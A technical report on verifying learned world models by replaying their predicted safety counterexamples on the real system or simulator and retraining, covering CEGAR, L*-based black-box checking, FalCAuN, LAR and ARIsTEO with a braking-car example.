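# Replaying counterexamples from neural world models on the real system to retrain the model

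## Three levels: the abstraction, the network and the real system

A world model is a learned model that predicts a system's next state or observation from the current one and an action. Planners use world models to compare actions before a robot or a car carries one out, and engineers use them to test a controller without using the real hardware. Most current world models are neural networks trained on recorded runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In their example, a robot is near a half-hidden obstacle. The model's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it.

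Because a neural world model takes little compute to run, one can search it for unsafe behavior in advance. The search needs a safety requirement, and the simplest kind is a set of bad states that the system must never enter. A counterexample is a start state and a sequence of inputs that lead the model to a bad state. This path is only the network's prediction, and the target system, meaning the physical machine or a detailed simulator standing in for it, may behave differently from the same start state under the same inputs. The loop described in this report therefore replays each counterexample on the target system, records what happens, and retrains the network on the result. A position paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), argues that agents should routinely work this way, refining a predictive model from experience while building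 a symbolic abstraction of it for verification.

As a running example, suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at once for an obstacle 40 m ahead. At a constant deceleration *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop from speed *v*. The car must stop short of the obstacle, so 40 minus the stopping distance measures how far the run is from violating this requirement. Such a measure is called robustness, and a negative value means a violation. If the network has learned *a* = 6 m/s², it predicts that the car will stop after 33.3 m, with a robustness of +6.7.

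### Splitting the abstraction

That prediction covers one start speed. A verifier has to cover all the starts and inputs that the requirement allows, and there are usually infinitely many. It covers them with an abstraction, a simpler description that groups many states into a finite number of cells so that a program can check every path between cells. If the start cell holds all speeds from 15 to 25 m/s, the abstraction contains a path from that cell to a crash, because the stopping distance at 25 m/s is 52 m. The car that starts at 20 m/s never takes that path.

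*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) introduced the standard way of dealing with such paths, known as CEGAR, for hardware designs and other models with finitely many states. The abstraction has a transition from one cell to another whenever some state in the first has a transition to some state in the second. Every path of the model therefore has a corresponding path in the abstraction. If no abstract path violates the requirement, no path of the model does, so the method is sound. For this to hold, the requirement must be about all paths, and no cell may mix states that the requirement distinguishes. For example, a state in which a car has crashed cannot share a cell with one in which it is moving.

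A real system can satisfy a requirement that its abstraction violates. For example, a traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into a single cell, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a loop from "go" to itself. The abstract light can then stay on "go" forever, which violates the requirement that red always returns, even though the real light satisfies it.

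The procedure therefore tests every abstract counterexample on the model. It takes all the start states in the path's first cell, computes every state they lead to in one step, and keeps those that lie in the next cell. It repeats this along the path. If any states are left at the end, the counterexample is genuine for the model. If the set becomes empty earlier, the counterexample is spurious, and the step where this happened shows what to repair.

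Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve numbered states in four cells of three, and an abstract path through all four cells. The forward computation finds that the reachable states along this path are {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then only {9}, and then none in the last cell. State 9 is reachable but has no transition into the last cell. State 7, in the same cell as 9, has such a transition, but no start state leads to it. Because the abstraction treats 7 and 9 as one state, it contains a path that does not exist in the real system. The repair is to split the cell so that 7 and 9 are in different cells.

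In the car's cell, 20 m/s corresponds to state 9, and the speeds that do lead to a crash, those above √(2·6·40) ≈ 21.9 m/s, correspond to state 7. Any cut between them will do. Cut at 21 m/s, and the worst case in the lower cell is a stop after 36.8 m. The abstract crash is gone. (With many variables the choice is harder. Finding the split that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues settle for a fast heuristic that gives a correct split, though perhaps not the smallest.)

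Each split permanently removes a spurious path and keeps every genuine one. If the system has finitely many states, the splitting must end, at the latest when every cell holds a single state, and the result is either a genuine counterexample or a proof. In practice it can end much sooner. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor with roughly 500 registers, three refinements were enough to expose a previously undiscovered bug.

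Speed is a continuous quantity, however, and with continuous quantities the method is no longer guaranteed to terminate. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues (2003), in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, extended the method to systems that mix discrete modes with continuous variables. The exact set of successor states in such a system can rarely be computed, so they enclose it in a larger set. They start with a quick test of whether the smallest distance between any trajectory and the target set is above zero, then add a tighter enclosure by polyhedra. A verdict of "safe" remains sound, but a spurious path can survive the test, and the splitting can go on forever. If a path cannot be eliminated, they advise suspecting a very thin safety margin and redesigning the system. This seems sensible for a controller that is still being designed, but less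 so for a network whose errors may have caused the thin margin.

Researchers have since replaced the underlying model with neural networks. The method in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) merges neurons to create a smaller network, such that verifying the smaller network also verifies the original. If a counterexample from the smaller network does not hold on the original, the method refines the smaller network. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) verify networks that choose actions. Here a path can also be spurious because the network would never choose an action the path requires, even if every transition on it is possible.

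In this work on networks, the checks go no further than the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and its guarantee also holds only relative to the world model. In the car example, the verifier has shown that a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in time, but not that the real car brakes at 6 m/s².

### Adding the target system

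Now suppose the network has learned *a* = 4 instead. It predicts that the car needs 50 m to stop and so reaches the obstacle still moving at about 9 m/s. Splitting cells will not remove this path, because the network predicts it from exactly 20 m/s. An engineer then takes the car to a test track, brakes from 20 m/s and measures a stopping distance of 33 m. The counterexample was a false alarm, because the learned model produces it but the target system does not. The network is wrong, and the remedy is to add the measured run to the training data and train again.

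If the car had reached the obstacle, the counterexample would have been a confirmed failure, meaning one that also violates the requirement on replay. Replays also confirm failures found in much more complicated models. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran robot controllers inside a learned video model, on scenes it had edited to include hazards, and then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on real robots.

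With all three levels in place the loop looks like this:

```
D ← exploration data from the target system
M ← world model trained on D
A ← coarse abstraction of M

while the replay budget lasts:
    p ← path in A that violates the requirement
    if there is no such p:
        return "no counterexample in M"

    c ← start state and inputs that make M follow p
    if there is no such c:
        A ← A with a cell split where p breaks off
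        continue

    r ← replay of c on the target system
    if r violates the requirement:
        return c as a confirmed failure

    D ← D + r + extra runs near the point where r leaves c
    M ← world model trained on the new D
    A ← new abstraction of M
```

Exploration data means data gathered independently of any counterexample. After retraining, the old cells may still be a good grouping, but the verifier has to recompute the transitions between them, because it built the abstraction to contain the behaviour of the old network. For example, when the car network's predicted braking deceleration changes from 4 to 6 m/s², the highest speed from which it predicts a safe stop rises from 17.9 to 21.9 m/s.

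Few systems run the whole loop. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) name CEGAR as their inspiration but have no cells to split. They directly search a numerical model that takes little compute to run, and retrain it whenever a failure turns out to be spurious. Others learn a finite automaton, which a model checker can search exhaustively without further abstraction. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson fit a set of simpler formulas to the network. The formulas approximate the network without enclosing all its behavior, so they can miss some of its failures.

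Although splitting and retraining look alike in the pseudocode, a split changes only one cell, while retraining changes weights that every prediction depends on. Retraining can therefore improve predictions on one path and worsen them on another, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the new network is better overall.

### What a replay requires

Replaying a counterexample on the real system can take a day of work, even though it is one line of pseudocode. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the work involved. The model was a hand-built simulator of a test track in Concord, California, so there was no network to retrain, but the step from predicted failure to real run is the same. In the scenario, a self-driving Lincoln turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The centres of the car and pedestrian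 had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement. The team took seven tests to the track, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian, and made 23 runs.

Two of the seven were predicted failures. In eight runs of these two, the car violated the requirement five times, once hitting the dummy.

Noise makes such results hard to interpret. The four runs of one predicted failure gave minimum distances of 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m, which amount to a collision, a violation and two safe passes. With only the last run, the counterexample would have looked like a false alarm. If a failure occurs in half of all runs, a single replay will miss it half the time, and four independent replays will all miss it one time in sixteen. A miss does more harm in this loop than in ordinary testing because the clean run goes into the training data, so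 the network learns that the situation is safe and stops predicting a failure that can really happen.

The replay must also start from the same state as the counterexample. On the track, GPS error could shift the car's starting position. The dummy's platform could not trigger automatically based on distance or time, so a person started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand. Small errors like these can change the result. If the braking car enters at 21 m/s instead of 20, its stopping distance grows from 33.3 to 36.8 m. Resetting is usually easy in a simulator but harder with physical equipment. In Concord, about eight people needed half a day to set up and calibrate, then another half day for some 25 runs.

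Sometimes the start state has no physical counterpart. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) notes that a model and its implementation generally do not share a state space, and so do not accept the same initial conditions. The problem is worse for world models that compress a history of camera images into a list of numbers, because a search over those numbers can reach a combination that no real history produces. It is safer to start the search only from states that the network computed from recorded observations.

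Testers also need a criterion for when a replay matches the prediction. The sign of the robustness is enough to compare verdicts. Finding where the trajectories diverge, which is where new data would help most, requires a tolerance. A tolerance in space alone is too strict because it would reject a run that follows the predicted path a fraction of a second late. *Conformance Testing as Falsification* therefore allows slack in both time and space. It requires every time window of width 2τ to contain a moment at which the two trajectories are within ε of each other. The right values of τ and ε depend on the equipment. Fremont and colleagues fed the parameters recorded on the track back into their simulator, five times for each of four runs. They measured worst-case deviation on a scale where a gap of one metre or a shift of one second counts as 1. Real and simulated car trajectories were between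 5 and 11 apart. The five simulations of a single run also differed from one another, by up to 3.7 on average, because the driving software and its interface were not deterministic, although the simulator was. A tolerance of 2 would therefore have rejected some repeat simulations of the same run.

Unobserved state is the most awkward of these difficulties because more careful work on the track does not remove it. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for the task on which a model was trained and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For the car, that variable is the road surface. If the network's state holds only speed and distance, replays on a dry day and a wet day can produce different outcomes for the same input, and retraining on that input cannot fit both.

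One replay adds only one trajectory, which can have little effect on a model trained on a large data set. Kötz and colleagues add each failed replay to the data and retrain from scratch on everything, so that the trajectories collected early do not bias the model. They also build known physics into the model, which reduces the number of runs needed. In the car example, if the network has to learn only the number *a*, a single stop from 20 m/s is enough to predict braking at every speed. A general-purpose network learns from the same stop how the car brakes between 20 m/s and zero, but almost nothing about how it brakes at 25 m/s. Extra runs around the point of divergence help to fill such gaps, and each costs the price of a run at Concord or in a simulator.

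### False alarms and missed failures

An abstraction is built to contain every path of the model beneath it, but a trained network need not contain every path of the real system. Training minimises an average error, and Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, observe that a model fitted this way describes the system well on average but does not bound how far the system can deviate from it. If the car's network is trained on equal numbers of dry stops at 6 m/s² and wet stops at 4 m/s², with squared error on the deceleration, it learns to predict 5 m/s². It then predicts a stopping distance of 40 m, which occurs on neither road.

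Safety properties transfer from a model to the target system if and only if the model is reachset conformant. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) defines this to mean that, for every test case and at every time step, the set of outputs the model can reach contains the set the target system can reach. With finitely many measurements, one can check this only for the samples at hand, not prove it in general.

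The 2026 method of Lützow and colleagues gets closer by leaving the fitted model unchanged and surrounding it with uncertainty sets, as small as possible but large enough to cover every measured run. With wet and dry stops in the data, the car's deceleration ranges from 4 to 6 m/s², the predicted stopping distance ranges from 33 to 50 m, and a search finds the crash. With dry stops only, the deceleration range shrinks to the single value 6 m/s². *Neural Abstractions* (2023) goes further and turns a network into a true enclosure of a system by having a solver certify a bound on the network's error over the whole domain. The solver needs the system's equations, so this works when the network simplifies a known model, but people usually learn a world model because nobody has those equations.

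A network can predict a failure that does not occur on the real system (a false alarm), or it can fail to predict one that does (a missed failure). Suppose it rains in the earlier example, where the network has *a* = 6. The real deceleration is now 4 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, but the network still predicts a stop with 6.7 m to spare. The verifier therefore finds no counterexample to replay, and the loop returns its verdict without collecting any data from the wet road. Because the loop replays only the failures that the network predicts, by itself it corrects only false alarms. It can find a missed failure by chance, if a replay goes wrong in a way that nobody predicted.

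The track tests in Concord caught a missed failure because Fremont and colleagues also ran cases that the simulator had predicted to be safe, a step that the bare loop omits. In one of those 15 runs, the car passed within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. The case was one of three that the team had chosen because they were close to predicted failures. The five runs of cases well away from any failure all stayed safe. This gives some support for using part of a replay budget near the edge of the predicted danger, though 15 runs are very few, and a search near the edge would not have found the rain.

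Current world models can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. In nominal scenes, the Veo video model predicted lower success rates than the Gemini Robotics Team measured on real robots. Such errors tend to produce false alarms, which replays can expose. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with reference simulators on pairs of similar conditions, where a robot's success rate is lower in one than in the other. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. A model that understates the drop may keep predicting success after the robot has begun to fail.

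Retraining can even replace a false alarm with a missed crash. The network had learned a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², which was too low for the dry test track but correct for the wet road. Retraining on the dry-track replay raised it to 6 m/s², so the network no longer predicts the crash on the next rainy day.

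## Learning a finite automaton and testing its counterexamples

Unlike the retraining of a neural network, an older form of the loop makes guaranteed progress, because its learned model is a finite automaton: a finite set of states, with a rule that gives the output and the next state for each state and input. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, designed it for testers who cannot see inside a system, such as customers running acceptance tests. A model checker can search the automaton directly, so there are no cells to split and the loop is short:

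```
H ← automaton learned from runs of the target system

repeat:
    p ← path in H that violates the requirement
    if there is such a p:
        r ← replay of p on the target system
        if r violates the requirement:
            return p as a confirmed failure
        w ← the part of p that r did not reproduce
    else:
        w ← a run on which H and the target system differ
        if testing finds no such w:
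            return "requirement satisfied"
    H ← H corrected with w
```

The method assumes that testers know the possible inputs, can always reset the target system to the same initial state, and know an upper limit on its number of states. The system must also be deterministic, and the car in the Concord track tests was not.

### Why each mismatch adds a state

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm learns the automaton and corrects it. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe the algorithm using two lists of input sequences. Access words lead from the initial state to the states found so far, and test words are run afterwards to tell those states apart.

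L* adds a new access word to its list only if, for each access word already there, some test word gives a different result after the new word than after the old one. Any two access words on the list must lead to different states of the target system, because if they led to the same state, every test word would give the same result after both. The number of access words therefore can't exceed the number of states in the smallest automaton that describes the target.

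The learned automaton has one state per access word. To find where a state goes on input *a*, L* runs the state's access word, then *a*, then each test word, and looks for an access word that gives the same results. If none does, L* has found a new state.

For example, suppose a device has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a lamp that is on exactly when the number of presses of *b* leaves remainder 3 after division by 4. L* starts with the empty sequence as its only access word and only test word. Pressing either button once leaves the lamp off, so the first automaton has a single state, in which the lamp is off. Then someone finds that *bbb* turns the lamp on.

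To locate the error, L* replaces the start of this run with the access word that the automaton treats as equivalent. Here, the automaton treats one press of *b* as equivalent to no press. If the two were equivalent, *bb* would give the same result as *bbb*, but *bb* leaves the lamp off. So *b* leads to a new state, and the test word *bb* separates it from the initial state.

The corrected automaton has two states and still predicts that the lamp is off after *bbb*, so the same run is a mismatch again. This time the error is in the second press, and L* adds *bb* as an access word and *b* as a test word. L* then checks where *b* leads from the third state. The lamp is on there, which matches none of the three states, so L* adds a fourth, and the automaton is now exact.

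Every mismatch adds at least one state in this way. Since the automaton starts with one state, a target with *n* states allows at most *n* − 1 corrections. For each correction, a binary search finds the faulty step in a run of length *w* with only about log₂ *w* further runs. With *p* possible inputs, filling in all the transitions takes at most about *n*²(1 + *p*) runs in total. The guarantee covers only the number of states, so a corrected automaton can still get the same run wrong, as the lamp example shows.

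### The equivalence query

Mismatches in the loop come from two sources, false alarms and equivalence queries. An equivalence query checks whether the learned automaton behaves exactly like the target system. It matters when the model checker finds no counterexample. For example, if the requirement is that the lamp never comes on, the first automaton satisfies it, so there is no counterexample to replay. Without an equivalence query, the loop would stop there and miss the failure.

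L* assumes a teacher who can answer this query and supply a mismatch whenever the answer is no. For a real system, the only way to answer is to test. Peled and colleagues show how much testing this can take with a combination lock, an automaton in which only one sequence of inputs leads to the last state and any wrong input leads back to the start. With *n* states and *p* inputs, there are *p*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. Until a tester has tried them all, the lock may look the same as a harmless system with no last state, so no method can rule out a failure in fewer than about *p*ⁿ⁻¹ steps in the worst case.

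If the learned automaton has *n* states and the target has at most *N*, a lock can hide only in the *N* − *n* states not yet found. The Vasilevskii–Chow method, which Peled and colleagues use, tests for one behind every known state. With *p* inputs, this takes on the order of *n*²·*N*·*p*^(*N*−*n*+1) steps. For an automaton with 20 states and four inputs, the formula gives 32,000 steps if *N* is 20, 41 million if it is 25, and 50 billion if it is 30. A cautious guess at *N* can therefore make the test too long to run, but if the guess is lower than the target's true number of states, passing the test doesn't show that the automaton is correct.

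Finding a failure is easier than ruling one out. Peled and colleagues first test assuming that the target has no more states than the automaton, then allow one more state at a time up to a limit. If there is a failure, the time to find it depends on the target's real size, however high the limit. They also prove that this time is polynomial for almost all randomly generated automata. Without a limit, testers can run the method for as long as they have time. Any violation of a safety requirement they find is still certain to be real. If they find none, either the target is correct or both it and its smallest counterexample are larger than some size that depends on the time spent.

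*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 77 automata that earlier researchers had learned from real network protocols and controllers. The systems violated 310 requirements in total. The loop found 304 of these violations at least once in 50 repetitions, and a single repetition found 278 on average. Where learning the complete automaton was feasible, finding a violation took on average 3% as many runs. For one system with 3,966 states, automata with about 14 states were enough to expose five violations.

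On systems that satisfied at least one requirement, the saving almost vanished, and the loop needed on average 92% as many runs as complete learning before it finished. This figure leaves out some of the testing an unknown system would need, because Pellen and colleagues simulated known automata and could stop testing as soon as the learned automaton was correct. With an unknown system, there is no such signal to stop, and they consider it typically unrealistic to know a limit on the number of states.

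Their equivalence queries relied on partly random tests, as most practical tools do. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared exact equivalence queries with random sampling, which can show only that a model is probably approximately correct. This means that, with high probability, the model is wrong on no more than a small share of inputs drawn the same way as the tests. That share can include a rare failure. If a failure needs ten particular inputs in a row and there are four inputs to choose from, a random sequence of ten triggers it about once in a million attempts.

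Checking every run against the requirement, including those made only for learning or testing, takes little extra effort. When Pellen and colleagues did so, the loop needed 21% fewer runs on average to find a violation. The same change would suit a loop with a neural network, because any run on the target system might reveal a missed failure.

### FalCAuN: a system with continuous speed

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) adapts the loop to systems with continuously varying quantities, such as speed. Waga tested the resulting tool, FalCAuN, on a standard simulation of an automatic transmission, which takes throttle and brake signals and returns the car's speed, engine rotation and gear. To make the set of inputs finite, Waga allowed only zero or full throttle and zero or full brake, which gives four combinations at each of 30 time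 steps. The automaton's outputs record only which side of the requirements' thresholds each quantity is on.

FalCAuN mainly adds a better search for mismatches. If the automaton satisfies a requirement that the simulator violates, any input sequence that produces the violation is also a mismatch. FalCAuN therefore searches for input sequences with low robustness on the simulator. Its most reliable version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, mutates and recombines sequences from a population of 150. FalCAuN compares each simulated run with the automaton's prediction and corrects the automaton at the first difference. This search looks directly for failures that the automaton misses, but it needs many runs of the target system.

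Waga compared it with a version of FalCAuN that uses purely random equivalence tests, and with Breach, an established tool that minimises robustness without learning a model. The table gives the number of requirements for which each tool found a violation, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Requirements | Number | FalCAuN, genetic | FalCAuN, random | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
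| Speed stays above a limit in third gear | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed stays below one limit until time 26, or is above another at time 28 | 9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Engine rotation never drops sharply in one step | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| After a low speed, the car stays below a higher speed for some time | 36 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

The random version did nearly as well as the genetic one here, so most of the advantage over Breach seems to come from the learned automaton and the coarse inputs. Extreme inputs work well for violating these requirements. To violate those in the third row, for instance, a car must go fast and then brake hard. The time limits also favoured FalCAuN, which had four hours for each group of requirements, while Breach had 15 minutes per requirement, or 135 minutes for a group of nine.

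The clearest benefit of learning a model was that it could be reused. For requirements of the kind in the last row, FalCAuN took 3 to 4 minutes on average whether there were 2 requirements or 18, because it used one automaton for all of them. Breach starts over for each requirement, and its total time rose from about 3 minutes to 12.

Reusing automata worked less well for requirements that had played no part in learning them. Waga took ten automata learned for the 36 requirements in the last row and checked them against four new requirements. The model checker found 34 counterexamples, of which the simulator confirmed five. Most of the 29 false alarms came close to a violation, typically within a few units of speed. This suggests that the automata were roughly right everywhere but precise only where the original requirements had directed the search. FalCAuN would normally have used these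 false alarms to correct the automata, but this experiment left out that step.

Making the system discrete introduces errors that cannot be corrected. A failure that needs half throttle cannot be found, because the automaton has no such input. If the speed exceeds a limit and drops back between two time steps, no output records it. Coarse outputs also hide differences that matter later. With thresholds at 80 and 90, speeds of 81 and 89 give the same output, but under full throttle the faster car passes 90 sooner, so L* has to add states to tell them apart. The automata for the 36 requirements in the last row had almost 1,900 states on average, and nothing guarantees that the number stops growing. With four inputs and 30 steps, there are about 10¹⁸ possible runs, too many to test exhaustively. Waga therefore treats FalCAuN as a testing tool and notes that its verdict of "satisfied" is not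 always correct.

Equivalence testing is also the slow part, because every test needs a simulation, while the model checker examines a small automaton quickly. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) reduces the amount of testing. When the automaton satisfies the requirement, its version of FalCAuN checks a stricter one, made for example by changing "or" to "and" or by shortening a time limit. For the braking car, the stricter requirement might be stopping within 35 m instead of 40. The automaton is more likely to violate it, and replaying the violation can reveal a mismatch that corrects the automaton without a long search. This made the loop up to 66% faster on the transmission. It also directs replays to the edge of the predicted danger, where the Concord team found its missed failure.

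### LAR: changing the abstraction instead

L* responds to a false alarm by correcting the model with the new run. In *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) change the abstraction instead. Their method, LAR, starts from recorded logs and suits systems that vary from run to run. It checks requirements that limit a probability, for example that a tank runs empty in at most 20% of runs.

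LAR first groups the logged states using only the conditions named in the requirement, such as whether the tank is empty. It then learns a Markov chain, an automaton whose transitions have probabilities, from the grouped logs. The learning algorithm arranges the logs as a tree and merges nodes with similar futures. If the chain breaks the requirement, the counterexample is a set of paths whose total probability is too high.

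One replay cannot confirm or refute such a counterexample, so LAR draws more runs from the system and counts how many follow one of its paths. After each run, a sequential hypothesis test compares how well the count fits a probability slightly above the limit with how well it fits one slightly below. The test stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set the chance of each kind of error, wrongly confirming or wrongly refuting the counterexample, at 5%.

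If the counterexample is spurious, LAR finds the transition whose learned probability most exceeds its frequency in the runs. It fits a linear classifier to separate the recorded states that made this transition from those in the same group that did not. LAR then uses the classifier as a new condition for grouping states and learns a new chain. This is how CEGAR splits cells, except that LAR uses a classifier because it does not have the equations. LAR adds the extra runs to its data, but it draws them to test the counterexample, so it draws none when the chain satisfies the requirement. In that case, it returns the chain as a proof obligation, because the system satisfies the requirement if the chain is a correct model of it, and someone still has to show that it is.

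For safety, Wang and colleagues tested LAR on a simulator of a water treatment plant. The simulator combined a translation of the plant's control software with differential equations for the water. The requirement was that the probability of the raw water tank running too low be at most 20% above their estimate from long simulations.

| Configuration | Estimated probability | Probability in LAR's model | States | Rounds |
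|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 274 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 930 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 974 | 20 |

LAR correctly reported that all three configurations satisfied the requirement. Two earlier learning methods produced no model within two hours when given the raw readings. When they grouped states using only the requirement's condition, they gave a probability of 1.

The third model's probability is well below the simulator's, however, so the model satisfies a requirement of at most 0.3 that the simulator violates. Most of the error came from a shortage of data. When Wang and colleagues kept LAR's final conditions and learned from five times as many runs, the probability rose from 0.227 to 0.300. A better grouping does not add runs, and LAR did not collect more because the model already satisfied the requirement. An expert judging the proof obligation would have to notice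 the problem in a chain of 974 states.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) presents ProbBBC, a tool for systems with random behaviour, which keeps more of the original loop. ProbBBC learns a model with both inputs and probabilities, and computes the strategy for choosing inputs that makes a given event most likely. It then runs the system repeatedly with this strategy to test whether the event is as frequent as predicted. If not, it looks for a run that shows the difference and returns it to the learner. If it finds none, it compares the model and the system on random inputs, so it continues to collect data where LAR would stop.

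### What a neural model lacks

The limit on corrections in L* holds only if the target has finitely many states that tests can distinguish. The braking car has infinitely many. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², it stops after 33.3 m from 20 m/s and after 33.7 m from 20.1 m/s, so each speed is a separate state. With exact measurements, L* would keep adding states forever. Rounding the distances would make the number of states finite but introduce the same kind of error as FalCAuN's thresholds.

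A neural network can represent all these speeds at once, but the number of corrections that false alarms can require is then no longer limited. There is also no number *N* from which to calculate how much testing would be enough to answer the equivalence query. A guided search like FalCAuN's still works with a network, since it needs only robustness values from the target system, but failing to find a mismatch doesn't prove that there is none.

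Corrections to a neural world model are also less certain to last. Once L* finds a test word that separates two states, the word stays on its list, so every later automaton keeps those states apart. A network has no such list, and after retraining it may still predict the crash that the replay ruled out.

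## Fitted surrogates for costly simulators: ARIsTEO and FReaK

Learning an automaton takes many runs of the target system, and some simulators are too slow for that. The satellite company LuxSpace has a model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day in orbit, so a thousand runs would take about 58 days. Two tools, ARIsTEO and FReaK, reduce the number of runs by searching a surrogate, a fast learned model that stands in for the simulator. They run the simulator mainly to replay what the search finds. Their surrogates are equations with coefficients fitted to recorded runs, so they can represent continuous quantities such as speed directly.

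In all of these studies, the target system is itself a simulator, so the researchers avoided most of the trouble that the Concord team had with resets and noise. However, a confirmed failure shows only that the simulator fails. The researchers did not replay any of these failures on a real satellite or car.

### Falsification and robustness

Kötz and colleagues use falsification, which searches for inputs that make a system violate its requirement. A falsification tool tries an input, calculates the robustness of the resulting run, and uses that number to choose the next input. It stops when the robustness is negative or the budget runs out.

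At a single moment, robustness is just a margin: if the speed must be below 30 m/s and it is 20, the margin is 10. For a requirement that must always hold, the robustness of a run is the smallest margin at any moment. For one that must eventually hold, it is the largest. Take the car that brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², 40 m from an obstacle:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
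| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 40 | 23 | 12 | 7 | 6.7 |

"The distance is always above 0" has a robustness of 6.7, the smallest number in the last row. "The speed eventually falls below 5 m/s, within two seconds" has margins of −15, −9 and −3. Its robustness is the largest of these, −3, so the run violates the requirement. With a limit of four seconds, the margins also include 3 and 5, and the robustness is 5.

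Requirements can also combine conditions. The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two conditions' robustness values, and the robustness of "A or B" is the larger. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's.

The inputs are signals that vary over time, so searching over them requires a finite description. LuxSpace's model takes as input the temperatures of four components over 24 hours. Menghi and colleagues describe each temperature by 16 points joined by a smooth curve, so the search is over 64 numbers.

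### How ARIsTEO works

ARIsTEO begins with a single run of the simulator. For the satellite, this gives almost 2.8 million samples, because the model records its outputs about every 0.03 seconds. ARIsTEO then fits a surrogate by system identification, the engineering practice of building equations from measured inputs and outputs. The user has to choose the form of the equations in advance. One of the simplest, ARX, predicts the next output *y* from earlier outputs and earlier inputs *u*, for example:

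*y*(*t*) = *a*₁*y*(*t*−1) + *a*₂*y*(*t*−2) + *b*₁*u*(*t*−2) + *b*₂*u*(*t*−3)

Fitting means finding the coefficients that minimise the mean squared error on the recorded data. S-TaLiRo, an existing falsification tool, then searches the surrogate for violations. It can try hundreds of inputs because each one takes very little compute. ARIsTEO replays any violation on the simulator. If the simulator doesn't reproduce it, ARIsTEO adds the new run to the earlier data, refits the coefficients and searches again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

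The form of the equations never changes, which limits what a refit can correct. Menghi and colleagues considered letting the loop switch forms, say from linear to nonlinear, but thought this could be too disruptive without good knowledge of the system. Suppose the surrogate for the braking car predicts stopping distance as a linear function of speed. Fitted to real stops from 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, the function is 2.08*v* − 10.4. If cars may start at up to 25 m/s, the search picks 25 m/s, where the predicted stopping distance is 41.7 m. The replay gives 52.1 m and confirms the crash. The prediction was 10 m too short, but the search still found the crash because the surrogate correctly predicted that stopping distance increases with speed.

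Now suppose cars may start at no more than 23 m/s. The line predicts 37.5 m at that speed, so the search finds no crash, although the real car needs 44.1 m to stop. Repeating the same four stops does not change the line, no matter how many times they are repeated.

Menghi and colleagues compared 35 configurations, five for each of seven forms, by how often and how quickly the loop found violations. The two best were linear, and they beat every nonlinear configuration on both measures. One possible reason is that the data start with a single run, which gives a more flexible form little to learn from.

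### ARIsTEO against direct search

Menghi and colleagues tested whether the surrogate helps by comparing ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which searches the simulator directly. A proper comparison on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years, so they used five fast public models instead. They set the budgets by timing both tools on the satellite model. For example, S-TaLiRo got seven simulations for every five rounds of ARIsTEO. The table shows how often each tool found a violation, averaged over six budgets with 100 repetitions each.

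| Model | ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care controller | 31% | 12% |
| Smart home, one input | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, two inputs | 7% | 8% |

ARIsTEO found about twice as many violations, averaging 48% against 24%. Menghi and colleagues summarise this as 24% more, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The transmission accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference. There was no gain on the smart-home models, which Menghi and colleagues suggest were harder to fit because they had more outputs and shorter simulations.

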